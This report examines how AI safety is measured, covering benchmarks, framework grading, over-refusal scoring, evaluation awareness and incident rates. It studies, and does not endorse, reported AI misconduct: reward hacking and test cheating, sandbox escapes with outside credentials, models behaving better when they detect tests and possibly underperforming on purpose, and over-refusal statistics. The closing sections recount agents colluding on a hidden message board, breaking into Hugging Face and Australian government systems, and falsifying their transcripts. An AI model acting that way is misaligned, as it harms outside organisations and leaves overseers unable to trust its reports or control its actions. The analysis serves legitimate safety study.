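The count covers only published tests, and companies may have run many more in private. They had little legal reason to publish, because China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, not the capabilities of the underlying models. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for US developers. Its most worrying finding is probably that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The inclusion of many minor variants in the count can't explain that finding.

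Chinese models get some outside testing. In July 2025, CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. But ChinAI, in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, notes that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so a customer can't use them to choose a model.

If a regulator set a target for the number of releases with safety test results, a developer could meet it by running one quick toxicity test on everything it released. That test would also count as much as a month of attacks by experts.

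### Grading safety frameworks

Graders can do better by reading the documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so others could check their judgement. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

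They also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 percent overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: which safeguards the company will use | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how the company looks for risks | 16% | 47% |
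| Analysis and evaluation: how much risk is too much | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues want a company's framework to state how much risk the company will accept, pick a measurable sign of danger, specify which safeguards must work once a model shows that sign, and require a pause if those safeguards fall short. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe", and most companies reserved the right to decide later about major steps such as a pause. Most also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

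Vague thresholds are still a problem. In a biology trial for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, graders estimated that expert teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without the model. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it.

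California's SB 53 could encourage this vagueness because it fines companies for breaking their frameworks, which makes precise commitments riskier than vague ones. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had already weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against aviation. A bigger problem is that companies score points for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and a written commitment may not match what the company does. Stelling and colleagues take the peer ceiling as evidence that better frameworks are feasible, which seems right. But a company could copy its rivals' best paragraphs and score three times the median without changing its practices.

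### Publishing more than people read

A developer can also bury a bad result in a long report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long. Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews such documents, admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reviews a successor's card, which is more than 200 pages long, and concentrates on what changed. This is reasonable, but a reader who looks only for large changes can miss a slow decline over several cards.

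A long card isn't evidence of bad faith, since a short one would leave out results that outsiders need. Anthropic's card also opens with a list of corrections, including figures labeled with the wrong model's name. Length becomes a problem when someone rewards it. OpenAI leads the AI Safety Index's Risk Assessment domain partly because it has a broader set of evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute. As with payment per test, extra tests are valuable only if each one covers a new danger.

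The number of tests is also a poor measure of how thorough they were. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A system card could list the same testers whether they had days or weeks.

### What safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 benchmarks suggests many tests would be weak evidence even if every developer reported the results honestly. Only 38 percent of the benchmarks base their definitions or measures on an established framework, external regulations or social standards. The rest rely more on their designers' own idea of what counts as safe, so it is hard to tell what a good score means.

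The tests are also simpler than real use. About 68 percent rely on single-turn interactions, in which the model gets one prompt and gives one reply. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and an attacker may spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. A single-turn test can't detect that an agent will delete the wrong folder after behaving well for 40 steps.

Most benchmarks test for risks that their designers already know about. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of the 210 benchmarks as tests of known risks, and only two as attempts to find entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 include a statement of which risks they leave out.

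Most of the benchmarks also don't measure the severity of failures, so a rude joke and instructions for making a weapon could each count as one failure. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only measure in 79 percent of the benchmarks. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, so a difference of a few points doesn't matter. They propose treating a failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do with bridges. That would stop a buyer from reading a 2 percent failure rate as a prediction of the rate in real use. Choosing the size of the margin would still take judgement, because few benchmarks have been compared with outcomes outside the test.

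### Independent trackers

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing. In late 2026 outside companies launched trackers that run the same tests on many developers' models.

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 percent.

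Another benchmark measures vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an AI reads, such as a web page or email. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent.

Differences this large are useful to a customer even if the tests are imperfect. Low rates need more careful interpretation. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that the target should be very close to zero because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 1,000 chances would cheat about eight times.

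Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which is a potential conflict of interest, although Nvidia's very poor result on prompt injection suggests that the partnership didn't bias the evaluations in Nvidia's favour.

On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines five evaluations and checks whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. For now it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons, and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is more debatable. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a high score doesn't indicate how a model handles the excluded harms.

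The index tests proprietary models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without any separate safety filters. This puts open models at a disadvantage, but a fair one, because someone with bad intentions could also run them without filters.

### Choosing the tests and the conditions

A developer that tests its own model can choose to publish only the flattering results. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no results on agent security for its GLM-5.2 model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests, trying to hijack the model through emails, calendar events and documents. It used the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, as a real attacker would. Z.ai may not have run such tests, but a buyer who read only Z.ai's report would have learned nothing about how well the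 model resists hijacking, a serious problem for many agents.

A developer can also choose the test conditions. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question through ChatGPT's website and through OpenAI's API, with and without web search, three times per condition. Turning on web search cut accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Without search, the model was less accurate through the website than through the API, which most benchmarks use. In up to 21 percent of cases, the model gave different answers to the same question under the same conditions.

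That's only one model, but the differences are large enough to let a developer choose a favorable number. The number of attempts alone, 15 in Gray Swan's case, can change the result a lot. Suppose each attack on an agent independently has a 1 percent chance of success. The failure rate is then 1 percent with one attempt and 14 percent with 15.

Chance variation between test runs can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 10 percent, and the developer tests it on ten different sets of 200 tasks. The lowest of the ten measured failure rates will typically be about 7 percent. If the developer publishes only that result, the agent's failure rate will appear almost a third lower than it is, even though every log entry is accurate.

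Comparing scores from different benchmarks doesn't solve this, because benchmarks can use the same name for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists a "safety score" that measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another that judges safety for a particular user, and a third that weights medical risks. A contract that pays for a better "safety score" should specify the benchmark, version, number of attempts and settings before anyone runs the test.

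### Training to the test

Once the funder has chosen the test, the developer can train its models on it. Yu and colleagues found that 89 percent of benchmarks use a fixed dataset. A model that has seen the questions in that dataset, or near copies of them, may learn the right answers without becoming safer in other situations. This can happen by accident, because many benchmarks are public and developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet.

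Models can also cheat on tests on their own initiative. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, which tests AI agents on improving other models. Some agents trained the models on the test data or downloaded models that someone else had already improved, so the designers had to make cheating checks part of the scoring.

The usual defence against developers training to the test is to keep some questions secret. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark has more than 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts, but only 500 are in the public set. A funder can compare results on public and secret questions to estimate how much a developer has trained to the test. If an agent fails 2 percent of the public tasks and 9 percent of equally difficult secret ones, the public score greatly overstates its safety.

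Secret test questions eventually become known, and replacing them costs money. Axios reports that tests able to measure advanced hacking skills are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing power. Solanke found that 137 of the 195 benchmarks had stale code repositories. An old test is attractive to a developer that wants a good score, because the developer has had years to prepare for it.

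### Refusing everything

A chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only harmful answers, such as instructions for making a bomb, even though the chatbot would be useless.

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 avoided making false statements by declining to answer up to 70 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Filters can cause the same problem. Mowshowitz estimated that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 interrupted about 5 percent of a user's ordinary queries.

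Anthropic has since reduced how often its safeguards block requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. If that's right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce such blocks, because customers leave a product that keeps refusing. A large bonus for fewer harmful answers would give companies a reason to block more.

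Safety tests can detect over-refusal by including harmless requests. Scale AI pairs each harmful prompt in Fortress with a similar harmless one, and publishes both a risk score and an over-refusal score. But it ranks models by the risk score alone, so a model that refused everything would rank first, with its poor over-refusal score shown only in brackets.

A joint score combines a model's scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis averages them, giving refusals more weight. NESSiE, a benchmark in Solanke's catalogue, is stricter because a model gets credit only if it both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information in the matching task. The table compares ways of combining the scores for four invented models. Both averages in the table give refusals double weight.

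| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Ordinary average | Harmonic average | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses everything on half of all topics, answers everything on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Usually tells harmful from harmless | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80–90% |

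With an ordinary average, the model that refuses everything no longer ranks first, but it still scores 67 percent. A harmonic average gives that model a score of zero, because it drops to zero if either rate is zero. Of the three methods, only scoring by pairs reveals the third model's flaw, which is that it reacts to the topic and can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

A funder could test agents in the same way. One task in each pair might ask the agent to clear out a folder it has permission to change, and the other might involve an almost identical folder it isn't allowed to change. The agent would earn credit only if it cleared the first folder and left the second alone. A developer could no longer improve its score by building an agent that hardly does anything, although it could still train on the pairs if it knew them in advance.

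### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It can improve a score even if the developer chose the tests fairly and kept them out of training.

Suppose an agent oversteps in 10 percent of tasks that it does not recognise as tests, and in 1 percent of those that it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured failure rate will be 8.2 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises four-fifths of them, the measured rate will be 2.8 percent, about two-thirds lower, although customers will be no safer.

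Something like this affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed that it suspected a test about 13 percent of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Anthropic's researchers found that patterns of internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed such patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more.

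Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and didn't think the model was trying to fool anyone. But this makes little difference to customers, because their requests won't give the model that reminder.

Models don't always mention it when they suspect they are being tested, so Anthropic added a measure of unspoken awareness to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. Signs of awareness appeared in 7.6 percent of turns, but the model put it into words in only 1.1 percent. Reading only the model's output would therefore have missed about six in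 seven of the turns with signs of awareness. The internal evidence was unclear in another 9.4 percent of turns, so this method also leaves some cases unresolved.

The problem has grown since. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. This is plausible, because a model that recognises more tests should score better if nothing else has changed, but it depends on whether the extra awareness affected the model's behaviour.

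Results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are more encouraging. Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

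Test awareness alone could explain this fall only if Mythos 5.2 recognised at least 92 percent of the scenarios as tests, assuming it behaved perfectly in those and no better than Mythos 5 in the rest. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same escape rate, 3.3 percent. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, though the exact share is unknown. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

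A model that is aware it is being tested can also deliberately underperform on capability tests, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower scores on some biology tests, but gives no evidence that it happened.

A funder could ask the developer to report each failure rate twice, once normally and once with the model's recognition of tests suppressed. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the normal score, though the suppressed model isn't quite the one customers use. Developers could also build tests from real work, which would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test material from genuine conversations, though their aim is to keep benchmarks close to how people use AI. Privacy limits how much of that material a developer can collect, and customers may not want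 their files in a test.

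## Measuring outcomes: incidents and harm

Counting harmful events in real use avoids having to predict from tests how agents will behave. The usual measure is an incident rate, the number of harmful events divided by the amount of use. For example, the invented developer had 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions. To calculate this rate, someone has to decide what counts as an incident, notice each one and report it.

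### How to build an incident rate

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, OpenAI's models collected data from four Australian public bodies in ways the company did not intend. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's description of the cases.

The most serious incident involved Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. A model got non-public access to a statistics service, ran commands, and retrieved internal files and credentials. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model retrieved configuration data and logs. In Victoria, agents retrieved health survey statistics that may or may not have been open to them. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. OpenAI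 reports that its models did not access any individual's medical or crime records.

The number of incidents depends on the definition. It is zero if an incident requires exposure of someone's personal records, and four if everything on OpenAI's list counts. If an incident requires a break-in, there is at least one, and it is unclear whether the Victorian case also counts.

A developer can publish a separate rate for each level of severity, so that the failed attempt in the fourth case doesn't count as much as the successful one in the first. It could instead combine the levels into one score that gives more points to worse incidents, but people will disagree about how many points each level should get.

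The rate also needs a measure of exposure, the amount of use during which an incident could have happened. If agents take on tasks that last twice as long, the number of unauthorised actions per session may double while the number per hour stays the same. The mix of tasks also affects the rate. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the attack. A developer that gave its agents fewer impossible tasks would probably have fewer incidents, even with the same model.

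The invented contract has a bigger gap in its measure of exposure. It counts only sessions of real use, but the Australian cases and the Hugging Face attack all happened during internal training or testing, so none of them would have changed the rate the funder was paying for.

Finally, an incident enters the rate only if someone notices it and reports it:

reported rate = true rate × share noticed × share of those reported

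Suppose the invented developer's monitoring detects half of all unauthorised actions, and its staff report every one they know of. The reported rates of 40 and 25 then correspond to true rates of 80 and 50. The reported fall of 37.5 percent is still correct, because the share of actions detected and the share of those reported both stayed the same. If these shares change, the reported rate can rise while the true rate falls.

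### Fifty years of counting injuries

The total recordable incident rate (TRIR) has been the main measure of safety at US workplaces for about half a century. An injury or illness is recordable if it involves loss of consciousness, or leads to medical treatment beyond first aid, days off, restricted work or a transfer to another job. The formula is

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 / hours worked

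A hundred people working full time for a year put in about 200,000 hours, so a TRIR of 1 means roughly one recordable incident per hundred workers per year. A company with three recordable incidents in 350,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.71. Companies use TRIR to choose contractors, evaluate managers and judge whether a safety programme worked.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues tested whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) is reliable enough to measure safety performance. Ten construction companies gave them monthly counts of recordable injuries, deaths and hours worked, covering 17 years according to the paper's summary and 15 according to its methods section. For each company, the researchers fitted several statistical models to the injury data, kept the best one, and ran simulations to see how much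 of the rate that model could explain.

The best model predicted the observed injury rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, so Hallowell and colleagues call the rate 96 to 98 percent random. A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths. This contradicts an old belief in the safety profession that minor injuries and deaths occur in fixed ratios and have the same causes, so that preventing cuts and sprains also prevents deaths.

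Some of this should be read with caution. The paper gives the total as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which must be a mistake, because ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers to reach it in 15 years. Deaths are also so rare that a modest link between them and injuries would be hard to detect. The funders included contractors, whose customers often judge them by TRIR. On the other hand, Hallowell and several co-authors had used TRIR in their own earlier research, so they were also criticising their own work.

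Their main statistical point doesn't depend on the companies' data. The table shows how precisely a company can know its true rate when its measured TRIR is 1.0. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, meaning the method used to calculate them captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time.

| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Recordable incidents | Range for the true TRIR |
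|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500 | 5 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 25,000 | 250 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

Reporting a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place takes about 300 million hours worked. By chance, a company with 100 workers and a true TRIR of 1 will have no recordable incidents in 37 percent of years and two or more in 26 percent. Giving its manager a bonus for an injury-free year therefore mostly rewards luck.

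Hallowell and colleagues conclude that comparing companies by TRIR is invalid in nearly every practical case. That seems right for small and medium-sized companies but too strong for very large ones. By their figures, the ranges for two companies with TRIRs of 1 and 2 don't overlap when each has 10 million hours worked.

A large AI developer has far more exposure than most employers. At a rate of 25 per million, 100 million sessions would produce about 2,500 unauthorised actions, and chance would typically change that total by no more than 4 percent. But most of these actions would be minor, and a precise rate of minor incidents is of little use for estimating the risk of catastrophe unless the two tend to rise and fall together. Hallowell and colleagues found no sign that they do in construction.

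One case hints that lesser misbehavior by AI models might predict serious incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible. It found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, had become more common as the run went on. But this is only one case, examined with hindsight, and the same thing may have happened in training runs that led to nothing serious.

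### When incidents are rare

Suppose an agent has completed n sessions without a severe incident. If the true chance of one is p per session, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 percent when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Any higher rate would make the clean record very unlikely, so

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

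After a million clean sessions, the true rate could still be as high as three severe incidents per million.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, is the best-known use of this reasoning. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for American drivers was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

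That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not answer the question before the cars went on sale.

For an AI catastrophe of the size that California's law describes, exposure is most naturally measured in time. If the industry went five years without one, the upper bound would be 3/5, or 0.6 a year, so the record would still be statistically compatible with an average of one catastrophe every 20 months. That bound is too weak to be reassuring, and it would be weaker still if models were becoming more capable, because the early years would then be weaker evidence about the later ones.

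Small counts make it just as hard to compare developers. Suppose one developer has two severe incidents and another has six, with equal exposure. If they were equally safe, each of the eight incidents would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as two against six, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 256 = 0.29

A gap this big would therefore appear 29 percent of the time between two equally safe developers. A customer might still prefer the one with two incidents, because weak evidence is better than none, but a regulator couldn't fairly call the other one more dangerous. With 2.5 times as much data and the same ratio, the counts would be five and 15, and the probability would fall to about 4 percent.

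These calculations assume that incidents happen independently, which is doubtful for AI agents. Copies of the same model share weaknesses and can influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Treating this as 700 separate incidents would produce a very narrow confidence interval around a rate estimated from one event.

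Death rates are even less stable than injury rates, so switching to them wouldn't help. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes counting safeguards instead. At a work site, an observer lists every hazard with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load, and checks whether each has a control that would protect workers even if they made a mistake. Warning signs and training don't qualify. In the paper's example, a crew lifting a pipe shelter faced nine such hazards and had adequate controls for five, so it scored 56 percent.

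An AI developer could similarly count its agents that can delete customers' files and report what share of them have a working technical barrier against deleting the wrong files. Every inspection would produce data, even in a year without incidents. But the score is a proxy, and Oguz Erkal and Hallowell illustrate theirs when they introduce it but give no evidence that high-scoring sites have fewer deaths. Agents may also find ways round a barrier that an inspector judged adequate.

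### Under-reporting

An employer can lower its TRIR without preventing any injuries. Stitches count as medical treatment, which makes an injury recordable, while a bandage counts as first aid, which doesn't, so a nurse who bandages a cut that needed stitches keeps it out of the rate. In a survey for a 2009 GAO report, more than a third of occupational health practitioners reported pressure from company officials or workers to give insufficient treatment to hide or play down injuries. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury.

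Safety bonuses may add to this pressure. Suppose an employer promises each of 50 workers $200 if nobody reports an injury this quarter. A worker who sprains a wrist must then either keep quiet or cost the team $10,000. GAO's *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012) estimated that 22 percent of US manufacturers had programmes that rewarded low reported injury rates.

Experts told GAO that such programmes could discourage reporting, but GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and neither found an effect. The official evidence that employers push to keep the count down is fairly strong, but the evidence that bonuses are the reason is much weaker.

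The AI developer's incentive could be far larger than $200. Under the sliding scale of $100,000 per point, measured over a million sessions, each unauthorised action the developer fails to report is worth $100,000. Over 100 million sessions it would be worth $1,000, so a bigger sample also reduces the reward for hiding any single incident, but the reward for hiding a fixed share of incidents would stay the same.

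Incidents may also be missing from the records because AI agents interfere with them. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, though all those it saw were small. Even a funder with full access to an honest developer's logs therefore can't assume that they are complete.

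### When better detection raises the count

A developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. Suppose that during the programme the invented developer replaces a monitoring system that detects half of all unauthorised actions with one that detects 90 percent.

| | Before | After, old monitoring | After, new monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate per million sessions | 80 | 50 | 50 |
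| Share noticed | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Reported rate | 40 | 25 | 45 |

The agents are equally safe in the last two columns, but the outcome contract would pay $1.5 million in one case and nothing in the other, so a developer that understood this would keep the worse system.

The funder can avoid this by having the developer run the new monitoring over old logs too, which would revise the starting rate from 40 to 72. The reported rate would then fall from 72 to 45, or 37.5 percent, the same as the fall in the true rate. Or the funder could plant harmless fake incidents and see how many the monitoring catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, dividing the reported rate by 0.9 gives an estimate of the true rate. This works only if the fakes are about as hard to notice as real incidents.

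Recorded software vulnerabilities surged in this way in 2026. Organisations had logged more than 100,000 for the year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of the flaws had presumably gone unnoticed for years, although AI-written code may have added new ones.

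Attackers are known to have exploited about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, much the same share as before, so the total number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. But because the total grew, the steady share implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. If researchers had merely been finding old flaws that attackers ignored, the share would have halved. Either attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, or defenders also got better at noticing attacks.

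AI incident counts can rise long after the period they cover. In a 28 July update to its first public statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large. The same review reached the Australian cases in mid-August. OpenAI's statement may still be correct, because those cases were smaller, but anyone counting June's incidents in July would have missed them. A funder should therefore hold back part of an outcome payment until the developer has had time to search its old records.

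### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. The dates below come from OpenAI's August account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
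| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, fixes some faults, and later resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack |
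| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI disclosed its role just a day after making the connection, but it took much longer to notice the problem. Its alert came eight days after the agents got onto Hugging Face's servers, and about seven weeks after an internal team had seen the early signs. OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. So the company didn't treat the behaviour as an incident when the team noticed it in May.

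The first public account was also incomplete. In July, OpenAI reported that models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but did not mention that agents had been working together through a message board. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal answers. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents from trying to manipulate the scoring.

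METR's report describes the limits of its investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report discloses any important removals. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions.

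METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did. Its biggest limit is that it cannot show whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, given the early signs. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and its remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process.

That question is now central to a lawsuit against OpenAI, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks, misled the public about its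 safeguards, and refused to give investigators detailed information about all its known incidents.

OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the state had singled it out for something every major AI laboratory had encountered. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations.

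The complaint and OpenAI's account differ on who discovered the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July revealed the problem and that it notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before that alert, so even by OpenAI's account its monitoring worked too late. By the complaint's account, the monitoring didn't work at all.

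Learning from an incident requires more than knowing that it happened. The Decoder reports that METR has since argued that independent investigators should also find out which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. An incident rate doesn't include this information, so a funder who wants fewer incidents next year will need the investigations as well as the rate.

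### Eighty-four days in Australia

The Services Australia case took longer to report. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, citing BBC News, reports that the first access was on 18 June and that OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the agency.

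OpenAI's statement supports this outline, placing the breach in June and its discovery in mid-August. IT-Online reports that the company told the Australian authorities in September through a general email address. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted it should have notified the government promptly.

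Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. Staff checked the inbox only once a day, and Services Australia took five days to pass the report to the national cyber security centre. The public learned of the breach from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 23 September, 97 days after it happened.

OpenAI had meanwhile published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, with six example reports, on 16 September. The Australian case wasn't among them. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, while the six came from faster tracks. Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because disclosing a weakness before its owner has fixed it can help attackers. The same risk is a reason to tell the owner privately and at once, which OpenAI took 30 days to do.

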